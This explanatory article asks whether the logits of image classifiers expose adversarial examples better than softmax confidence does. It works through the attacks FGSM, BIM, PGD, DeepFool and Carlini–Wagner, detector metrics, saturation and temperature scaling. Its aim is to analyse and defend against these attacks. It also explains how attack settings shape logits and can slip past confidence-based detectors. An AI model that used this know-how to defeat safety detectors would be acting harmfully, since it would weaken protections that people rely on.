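# Detecting adversarial images from logits instead of softmax confidence

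## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each picture, it computes one raw score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax formula then turns the logits into numbers that behave like probabilities, and the largest of these is the *softmax confidence*. A high softmax confidence doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because classifiers can be fooled by *adversarial examples*. These are images that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the classifier give a wrong class, often with a confidence close to 100%.

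In a short workshop paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) concluded that adversarial noise has "fooled" the softmax values but not internal representations such as the logits, which the network computes one step before softmax. If they are right, signs of tampering remain visible in the logits, and an engineer could add a detector that reads them to a finished network without retraining it, since every classifier of this kind already computes logits.

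### From image to class

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a network to read scans of handwritten digits, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey values. The network's first layers slide three-by-three filters across the grid and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and two pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After five filter layers, the image has become 128 grids of six by six numbers, or 4,608 numbers in all, which a further layer reduces to 128. Those 128 activations of the last hidden layer are the *feature vector*.

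What follows is simple arithmetic. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$. Each class $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and its logit is a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

(Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, who built a different detector on the same scores, leave the constant out.) A logit can be negative and has no upper limit. Softmax makes all the scores positive and forces them to add up to 1:

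$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three classes matter, and their logits are 5 for "7", 3 for "1" and 1 for "9". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the network answers "7" with a softmax confidence of 86.7%. The *logit margin*, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 2.

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order because the exponential function always rises and all classes share one denominator, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. If an attacker has made the network read a 7 as a "3", the logit for "3" is the largest one too, and a user who read the logits directly would get the same wrong answer. "Not fooled" is therefore a claim about detection. The ten logits of the doctored 7 are supposed to differ in size or pattern from those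 of a genuine image, even where the ten probabilities look ordinary. This is at least possible, because softmax drops the absolute level of the logits.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a *loss*, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. An attacker can use the same loss, but changes the image's pixels instead of the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

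### What attackers do

The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early known attacks of this kind to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for spam filters. An effective method for building them against neural networks followed in 2013. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with ordinary noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

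*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known explanation of how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a logit. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixels by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the weighted sum of the pixels grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With $n = 784$, $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sum grows by 7.84, more than enough to overturn the margin of 2 in the example above. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but the paper argues that it behaves linearly enough for the effect to carry over. If so, the attack changes the logits themselves, which gives some reason to doubt that logits are unaffected by it.

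An attack is *targeted* if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and *untargeted* if any wrong class will do. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the network fully and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's inner workings and may only be able to submit images and see its outputs. Black-box attackers can instead build the image against a network of their own, because adversarial examples often fool other networks too. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this with a printed adversarial photograph of a washing machine, which a phone app misclassified even though they had made the image without access to the app's model.

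Attackers also need a way to measure how much they have changed an image. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use $L_0$, the number of pixels changed, and note that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

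What matters most for the logits is when an attack stops. *Fixed-budget attacks* raise their objective as far as they can within a set limit on the perturbation. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and ends there, whether or not the class has changed:

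$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct class. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their digit classifiers misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in small steps, clipping every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value after each one. They set the number of steps beforehand. For a limit of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, their rule gives ten steps of one grey level each, and the attack completes all ten even if the class flips at the third. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' version of projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is nearly the same procedure but starts from a random point inside the allowed region.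 In their study of the loss, they ran PGD until the loss stopped rising, and 100,000 random starts around the same image all ended at similar values. They took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients will hardly do better. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes PGD as still the standard attack of its kind. Neither method stops at the class boundary, so both can drive the wrong class to a very large logit margin.

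*Minimum-distance attacks* look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is an untargeted attack of this kind. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the class changes. It then enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. On the networks they tried, the perturbation was typically about five times smaller than the one FGSM needed, and more than ten times smaller on large photographs. When an image has only just crossed a boundary, its two largest logits are almost equal, so neither class can have much more than half of the probability. A DeepFool image therefore tends to have a low softmax confidence, unlike a typical BIM image.

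The attack of Carlini and Wagner is targeted and minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation $\delta$ and a penalty for not yet having reached the target class $t$:

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

A search over the constant $c$ finds the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack goes. At $\kappa = 0$, Carlini and Wagner's default, the penalty stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit. At $\kappa = 10$, it keeps falling until the target leads by 10, which with ten classes means a softmax confidence of at least 99.96%. Raising $\kappa$ therefore moves the attack from low-confidence errors to very confident ones, but requires a larger perturbation.

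Carlini and Wagner deliberately built the penalty from logits rather than probabilities. They compared seven penalties and found that cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly suggested, did worst. Near the original image, the softmax probability of the target class is so flat that its gradient nearly vanishes (about $2^{-20}$ on average, against $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example), while the target's logit changes almost linearly between the two images. So one of the standard attacks of the period already worked directly on the logit margin about three years before Aigrain and Detyniecki argued that adversarial noise does not fool the logits.

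### How to score a detector

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Its *true positive rate* is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of natural images that it flags by mistake. For example, a detector that flags 90 of 100 adversarial images and 50 of 1,000 natural images has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. In a service where one image in a thousand is adversarial, this detector would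 correctly flag 900 images in a million, but it would also flag almost 50,000 natural ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two natural images score 0.5 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average. A value below 50% means that natural images usually score higher. This happens when a detector treats low confidence as suspicious but an attack produces images with higher confidence than natural ones.

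False positive rates from different papers can't always be compared directly, because papers may differ in which images they count as positive. Aigrain and Detyniecki count correctly classified images as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of misclassified images that the detector accepts as correct. Swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it generally changes the false positive rate at a given true positive rate.

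### The baseline from 2016

The claim responds to the practice of distrusting a classifier when its softmax confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this practice a standard point of comparison in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They knew that softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a classification is correct. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it misread. But correctly classified images score higher still, so ranking images by confidence is useful even when the confidence values are inaccurate. For telling correct from incorrect answers, the baseline reached an AUROC of 97% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

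Those figures cover mistakes made without an attacker. The same paper also tested *out-of-distribution inputs*, images unlike the training data, but left adversarial images to a companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). There, Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that an adversarial image is easy to detect from its softmax values if the attacker stops when the wrong class reaches about 50%, because natural images usually score higher. They conceded that an attacker can avoid this by aiming for a typical softmax output, though this requires altering the image more heavily. The baseline's inventors had therefore not promised protection against attacks, but Aigrain and Detyniecki used it as one of the two methods that their own detector, a small network trained on the logits, had to beat.

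Softmax confidence still has that role. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it among the early detection methods, along with the energy score, which uses all the logits. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls both useful baselines because they take little compute, but warns that both may miss adversarial images that the classifier confidently misclassifies. If this is true of the energy score, access to the logits is not enough by itself, and much depends on what a detector computes from them.

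## What information does softmax discard?

In exact arithmetic, softmax discards one number per image. Rounding on a computer loses more information, which explains much of what researchers have called the "masking" effect of softmax. A detector can avoid the rounding loss without access to the raw logits, but it can't recover the discarded number from the probabilities without some information about the network.

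### The exact loss

Suppose that every logit rises by the same constant $c$. Each exponential in the softmax formula grows by a factor of $e^c$, and so does their sum, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Every logit in (16, 4, 2) is 7 higher than in (9, −3, −5), but softmax gives both the same probabilities, about 99.9993%, 0.0006% and 0.0001%.

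Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that nothing else is lost:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The log-probability of class $i$ is $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit for that class. The last term, the *log-sum-exp* of the logits, is the same for every class, so the difference between any two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For example, the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, equals $\log p_1 - \log p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest probabilities. The exact probabilities from a ten-class network therefore determine its ten logits up to a single constant added to all of them.

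The log-sum-exp is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. It is about 16 for the logits (16, 4, 2) and about 9 for (9, −3, −5). Because softmax discards the log-sum-exp, it roughly discards the size of the largest logit. The negative of the log-sum-exp, called the energy, is itself a detection score.

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for copying a classifier that shows its users only probabilities. The method needs logits, so it estimates them by subtracting from each log-probability the mean log-probability of the same image, which gives the logits minus their mean. On three networks, the average error of these estimates was at most 0.00002, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 for uncorrected log-probabilities. The error for any one image is the size of its mean logit, so the mean logit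 must have been almost exactly zero for individual images. Anyone with accurate probabilities from those networks could therefore compute the number that softmax discards.

### Why the missing number can be predictable

One explanation is how networks learn. For one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,\phi(x)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities $p_k$ sum to 1, and so do the $y_k$, so the gradients sum to zero across classes. A plain gradient step therefore doesn't change the sum of the class weights.

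*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax classification layer conserves these sums and has no other independent conserved quantities. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the rule from a more general symmetry. If adding the same constant to every parameter in a group never changes the loss, training in very small gradient steps conserves the sum of those parameters. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls the sum towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, do not conserve the sum.

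The mean logit of an image is the average class weight vector multiplied by the feature vector, plus the average of the constants $b_k$. If both averages are zero, the mean logit is zero for every image, including adversarial ones. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that trained networks came close to this, from a small digit classifier to one trained on ImageNet. The constants were small, and the weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions. Vectors of equal length that are spread perfectly evenly average to zero.

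This can't hold exactly in every network, since *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD raised the mean logit of most ImageNet images. An engineer can easily check a trained network by averaging its class weights and constants. If the result is negligible, the network's logits hold no information that its log-probabilities lack.

Aigrain and Detyniecki plotted the smallest and largest logit of each image and found that correctly classified digits tended to have higher values of both. The separation disappeared when they plotted the smallest and largest probabilities instead. This could be because softmax discards the constant common to an image's logits, or because it squeezes the largest probabilities towards 1 and the smallest towards 0, where a plot can't show them apart. Logits can be separated in this way even if their means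 are the same. For example, (8, −4, −4) has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum than (5, 0, −5), but both sets have a mean of zero, so a reader who knew this could recover them from their log-probabilities. Plotting log-probabilities would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

### Saturation and rounding

How close the softmax confidence comes to 1 depends on the lead of the top logit over all the other classes taken together:

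$$m = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j \neq \max} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

As $m$ grows, the confidence approaches 1 without reaching it in exact arithmetic, but a computer eventually rounds it to exactly 1. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold. In a number format with $b$ significant bits, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{1-b}$, and anything smaller than half that gap is lost when added to 1. The confidence therefore becomes exactly 1 when $e^{-m} < 2^{-b}$, or $m > b \ln 2$. The threshold is 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits, it is 5.5, where the true confidence is 99.6%.

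The lead $m$ lies between the logit margin minus $\log(K-1)$ and the margin itself. So in 32-bit arithmetic, a ten-class network reaches a confidence of exactly 1 at a margin between 16.6 and 18.8, depending on the other logits. With 1,000 classes, the range is 16.6 to 23.5.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this rounding "Softmax Collapse" and studies its effects on training. For detection, the smaller probabilities are useful because they stay accurate at much larger margins than the largest one does. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that 32-bit software loses any number below about $10^{-7}$ when adding it to 1, but can represent numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$, so the small probabilities stay accurate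 until $m$ is near 88. With logits (40, 4, 2), the confidence is exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but the runner-up still has a probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and the margin can be recovered from its logarithm, −36.

With (400, 4, 2), the small probabilities vanish as well, and the output is 1, 0, 0. Even then, the margin needn't be lost. Standard software computes log-probabilities directly from the logits:

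$$\log p_k = (z_k - z_{\max}) - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$$

For the runner-up this gives −396, because the program never has to store the tiny probability. Someone who receives only the finished probabilities would get minus infinity for the logarithm of the runner-up's probability.

### The lemmas of 2018

The argument that saturation hides adversarial examples predates Aigrain and Detyniecki's paper. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) objected to calling an adversarial example strong when its softmax confidence is high. They considered arithmetic that cannot represent positive numbers below some $\delta$, so any probability below $\delta$ becomes 0 and any above $1-\delta$ becomes 1. Their first lemma is that once the confidence reaches 1, raising the largest logit further does not change the output.

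The lemma depends on limited precision, since in exact arithmetic a higher top logit always means a higher confidence. It also assumes coarser rounding than floating-point arithmetic, because it rounds the small probabilities to 0 whenever it rounds the large one to 1. It better describes a service that reports probabilities to a fixed number of decimals. To four decimals, even the logits (16, 4, 2) give probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

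Softmax can give the same confidence to images whose top logits differ greatly. In one example, a photograph of an arctic fox was altered so that ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet model, classified it as a radio. Three versions had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, and all had a confidence of 1. The highest top logit for any natural image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. The attack raised the radio logit directly and had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the example doesn't show how large logits get under ordinary attacks.

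Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, repeated the observation with standard attacks. They ran targeted BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack ($\kappa = 40$) for 100 steps on 1,000 images. Average confidence reached 100% within a few steps, and the average top logit kept rising after that.

An untargeted attack can also keep widening the gap between logits after the softmax confidence saturates. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, which is 1 for the wrong class and −1 for the correct one when the wrong class has all the probability. The loss therefore grows as fast as the gap between the two logits, and BIM and PGD still have a gradient to follow even though the confidence no longer changes.

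On natural images, saturation seems to do little harm. Pearce and colleagues found that some familiar and out-of-distribution images shared a confidence of 1.00000, so no threshold could separate them. To measure the effect, they multiplied all logits by 0.1 before softmax and recomputed the AUROC, using the entropy of the probabilities as the uncertainty score. The rescaling made no difference for networks trained from scratch on five datasets, and raised the AUROC by 0.0 to 0.8 percentage points for a pretrained network adapted to five other datasets. They did not test adversarial images, where saturation is most likely to matter because a fixed-budget attack may push the margin much further than any natural image would.

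### How two inflated logits can look like doubt

Saturation gives strong attacks similar, high softmax confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues' second lemma concerns adversarial images with low softmax confidence. It states that raising the largest logit doesn't raise that class's probability if the logit of another class with non-zero probability increases more.

The logits (400, 399.6, 2) and (12, 11.6, 2) both give a softmax confidence of about 0.60. In each case the third class is so far behind that practically only the difference of 0.4 between the first two logits matters, which gives a confidence of about $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$. A user who sees only the confidence would take either image for an ordinary borderline case, although the first has two enormous logits.

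The lemma is too general as worded. If the logits change from (1, 0, 0) to (6, 5.5, 0), the second class gains more than the first, yet the confidence rises from 58% to 62% because the third class loses nearly all its probability. The lemma holds once the remaining classes have rounded to zero, which again depends on limited precision. The logits (400, 399.6, 2) give an ordinary-looking confidence of 0.60 even in exact arithmetic. Their exact log-probabilities are about −0.5, −0.9 and −398.5, and the last of these is a clear warning that rounding removes.

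Ozbulak and colleagues built such images by following the gradients of two target classes at once, always giving more weight to whichever class was less likely. For 2,000 images made against one ImageNet network, the confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout, while the share that also fooled a second network kept growing. The confidence therefore did not reflect the attacks' growing strength, as measured by that share. The researchers add that raising the logits of more than two classes would lower the confidence further.

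A detector that treats low confidence as suspicious might still flag these images, along with ambiguous natural images. The adversarial images are more likely to evade a detector that checks only for excessive confidence, or to mislead a researcher who judges an attack's strength by its confidence.

### What temperature scaling brings back

*Temperature scaling* divides all logits by a number $T$ before softmax. With $T = 1$ nothing changes, and a larger $T$ shrinks every difference between logits. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image before scoring. This change is in the direction that raises the image's top softmax score.

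ODIN detects out-of-distribution inputs by combining temperature scaling, with $T = 1000$ throughout, and small input perturbations. In one test, a CIFAR-10 network had to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from cropped ImageNet images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the share of ImageNet images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% with plain softmax confidence to 4.3% with ODIN. The test measured the combined effect of both techniques, and it used unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones.

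The examples used so far show what the temperature alone can do:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 (32-bit) | Confidence at T = 100 | Top logit minus mean | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 4, 2) | 0.999993 | 0.363 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| (9, −3, −5) | 0.999993 | 0.363 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| (40, 4, 2) | 1 | 0.420 | 24.7 | 40.0 |
| (400, 4, 2) | 1 | 0.964 | 264.7 | 400.0 |
| (12, 11.6, 2) | 0.599 | 0.345 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
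| (400, 399.6, 2) | 0.599 | 0.496 | 132.8 | 400.5 |

At $T = 100$, softmax gives different outputs for the two saturated cases, and also for the two that looked equally undecided. The temperature must be high enough for the logits. At $T = 10$, (400, 4, 2) becomes (40, 0.4, 0.2), and the top softmax probability still rounds to 1. The first two rows have identical outputs at every temperature, because their logits differ by a constant $c$. Dividing by $T$ changes that constant to $c/T$, which softmax also removes.

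Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, give an expansion that shows what the confidence measures at high temperature. They needed it to find out why ODIN's change to the image has less effect than a linear calculation predicts. Write $\bar z$ for the mean of the logits and $s^2$ for their variance. For large $T$, the expansion then comes to:

$$\log p_{\max} \approx -\log K + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T} - \frac{s^2}{2T^2}$$

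Here $\log K$ is fixed. The middle term is linear in the logits unless the predicted class changes, and the last term depends on how widely the logits spread. For (16, 4, 2) at $T = 1000$, the linear term is 0.0087 and the spread term is only 0.00002. On the four ImageNet classifiers that Szymkowiak and colleagues examined, everything after the linear term had a negligible effect on the changes they measured, so ODIN's score is in effect the top logit minus the mean logit. The approximation is rougher for extreme logits. For (400, 399.6, 2) at the same temperature, the spread term is about 13% of the linear term.

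Liang and colleagues had reached much the same result from their own expansion, which suggests why a high temperature helped them. Familiar images tended to have a top logit further above the others, which raises the score. But their remaining logits also tended to be more spread out (a dog image gets a higher logit for "cat" than for "truck"), which lowers it. A high temperature suppresses the effect of this spread while keeping the effect of the top logit's lead. After that, raising $T$ further doesn't help, and in their tests the benefit levelled off at around $T = 100$.

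### Which detectors can gain from logits

Any score that depends only on differences between logits can be computed equally well from accurate log-probabilities. This includes the logit margin, the top logit minus the mean, the variance of the logits, and softmax confidence or entropy at any temperature. Such a detector may well beat plain softmax confidence, because it can use all the differences and avoid saturation. But the improvement would come from making better use of information already in the probabilities, so a user without access to the logits could get it too if the service reported log-probabilities precisely enough.

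Using logits instead of softmax probabilities can only improve scores that depend on the logits' absolute level, such as the largest, smallest or mean logit, or the energy. Even then, the additive constant that softmax discards must vary in a way that separates adversarial from natural images. If the mean logit is always zero, the log-probabilities determine these scores too.

The standard attacks don't target any particular common level of the logits. Cross-entropy depends only on probabilities, and the penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack contains only a difference between two logits, so adding a constant to all logits changes neither. If an attack shifts the common level, it does so as a side effect of changing the features. Such a shift could help detect the attack because the attacker made no effort to hide it.

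A small network trained on raw logits, like Aigrain and Detyniecki's, can use both the differences between logits and their overall level. If it beats softmax confidence, we can't tell which of them helped, because that baseline reduces the whole output to one number. A fairer test would be to train the same detector twice, once on logits and once on log-probabilities computed directly from them. The results would suggest that the level, which softmax discards, was useful only if the detector did better on logits.

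## Do attacks raise or lower the logits?

The absolute level of the logits can help a detector only if attacks shift it in a predictable way. Published measurements seem to conflict, because attacks lowered the logits in one experiment and raised them in two others. Differences in when each attack stopped, which loss it used and how much it could change the image explain much of the conflict. The network also matters, but its effect is harder to explain.

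### The conflicting measurements

Aigrain and Detyniecki found that attacks lowered the logits. In their MNIST network, the top logit averaged 16.5 for natural digits, 10.8 for BIM images, 8.8 for FGSM images and 3.4 for DeepFool images. The standard deviation was about 5 for both natural and BIM images, so the two overlapped considerably. The smallest and mean logits were also lower under attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggested that an attack can raise a class's softmax probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's own logit.

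Ozbulak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. They altered an image of an arctic fox so that its logit for "radio" reached about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among natural images, the highest logit was about 52 across all classes and about 23 for "radio".

Li and colleagues ran ten steps of untargeted PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 16 grey levels out of 255. The mean logit rose for most images.

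These papers measured two different quantities, the top logit and the mean logit. With 1,000 classes, raising one logit by 50 raises the mean by only 0.05, so the top logit can rise sharply while the mean hardly changes. Both quantities fell on MNIST, but the top logit rose in the ResNet-50 experiment and the mean logit rose under PGD on ImageNet. These two reversals may have different causes.

### Down to the boundary and up again

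Suppose an image has logits (16, 4, 2) and the first class is correct. An attack lowers the first logit and raises the second by the same amount. After each has changed by 6, the logits are (10, 10, 2), and the image lies on the class boundary with a top logit of 10. After another 6, they are (4, 16, 2), and the wrong class has the logit that the correct class started with. After another 14, they are (−10, 30, 2), and the top logit is far above its original value. The same attack can lower or raise the top logit, depending on when it stops.

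How far the top logit falls depends on how the attack closes the gap. If the attack only lowers the correct class's logit, it reaches the boundary at (4, 4, 2). If it only raises the wrong class's logit, it reaches the boundary at (16, 16, 2), and the top logit never falls. Aigrain and Detyniecki's explanation describes the first case, and their DeepFool result fits it well. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the second-largest logit must have been close to the largest, which averaged 3.4.

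BIM continues after the class has changed, yet the top logit of the BIM digits was below the natural level, possibly because the attack didn't get far past the decision boundary. The paper doesn't give the attack's perturbation limit or number of steps, but its softmax results fit this explanation. Correctly classified digits had a higher softmax confidence than BIM digits in 76% of comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the figure was only 14.4%, so the BIM images usually had the higher confidence. BIM may well have raised the top logit on CIFAR-10, but the paper reports logit levels only for MNIST.

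### What the loss does after the class has changed

The cross-entropy for correct class $y$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the correct class's logit:

$$J = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

Differentiating this with respect to $z_k$ gives the gradient $p_k - y_k$ mentioned earlier. The log-sum-exp contributes the softmax probability $p_k$, and the last term contributes −1 for the correct class only. An untargeted attack increases $J$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with its chosen class and decreases $J$, so its push on each logit has the opposite sign.

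The table shows how strongly each attack pushes the wrong class up and the correct class down when only those two classes matter:

| Wrong logit minus correct logit | Push in an untargeted attack | Push in a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | almost exactly 1 | 0.000000002 |

An untargeted attack on a confidently classified image starts with a very small gradient and ends with a large one. In a targeted attack, the gradient shrinks as the target class's probability approaches 1.

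FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient moves the pixels as far as a large one. This is why, in the 2019 follow-up to Ozbulak and colleagues' paper, the top logit could keep rising under targeted BIM even after the average confidence had reached 100%. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding eventually makes the computed push on the target's logit exactly zero, once that logit leads the others by about 17. The other classes still have small non-zero probabilities, so the gradient continues to push their logits down but no longer pushes the target's up.

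Some losses do not reward an attack for scaling up the logits. One is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is part of the attack suite AutoAttack. DLR is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (12, 10, 4) and the second class is correct, the DLR loss is 2/8, or 0.25. Doubling every logit gives 4/16, which is still 0.25, while the cross-entropy rises from about 2.1 to 4.0. An attack that uses DLR can therefore run for its full number of steps without the loss favouring larger logits.

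### How far the budget lets the logits grow

The 2018 attack on ResNet-50 raised the radio logit directly instead of using cross-entropy, so the gradient of its objective with respect to that logit never shrank. The only limit on pixel values was the range 0 to 255, which let the logit reach about 77 times the natural maximum.

Most image classifiers, including ResNet-50, use ReLU units, which replace negative activations with zero. As long as the same units stay active, every later step is a weighted sum plus a constant, and so is each logit as a function of the pixels. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula for the logits in each. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. If we scale an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\beta$, it must eventually enter a region that it never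 leaves. From then on,

$$z_k(\beta x) = \beta s_k + a_k$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. If the two largest slopes are 3 and 2, the lead of the top class grows by 1 for each unit of $\beta$, without limit.

Hein and colleagues used this structure in 2019 to explain overconfidence far from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) summarises their result as showing that scaling an input in this way places all the probability on a single class. Ulmer and Cinà prove, under mild assumptions, that common measures of uncertainty also settle at a fixed level when an input moves far enough from the training data. The logits keep changing after the softmax output has stopped, which is one reason to use them.

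Along such a line, the top logit's lead over the others must grow, but the top logit itself need not. With slopes of −1 and −3, the logits at $\beta = 100$ are about −100 and −300. Softmax confidence is practically 1, but the top logit is far below zero. A detector that checks only for large positive logits would miss such an input.

A small perturbation budget limits how much an attack can raise a logit. Within one linear region, a change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can raise a logit by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its pixel gradients. More generally, any strict limit on the perturbation bounds the logits of a given network. Ozbulak and colleagues expected that a penalty on distance would make their perturbations subtler without changing the logits they reached, but this can't hold for a strict limit. The network can produce logits of 500 or 4,000, but that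 doesn't show what logits a detector would encounter in an attack that a person wouldn't notice.

Their transfer experiment is more informative about what a rising logit means. They made 2,000 adversarial images against VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, and tested them on ResNet-50 as the attack progressed. VGG-16's softmax confidence reached 100% almost at once, but its top logit kept growing, as did the share of images that also fooled ResNet-50. The top logit therefore still reflected the attack's progress after the confidence had stopped doing so, though the perturbation was again unlimited.

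### What the energy measurements add

A separate line of research gives the broadest comparison of attacks. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) reinterprets an ordinary classifier as a model of how likely each image is, with lower energy meaning a more likely image. The energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, which is within 2.3 of the negative of the top logit for ten classes and within 6.9 for 1,000. If an attack lowers the energy by more than that, it must have raised the top logit.

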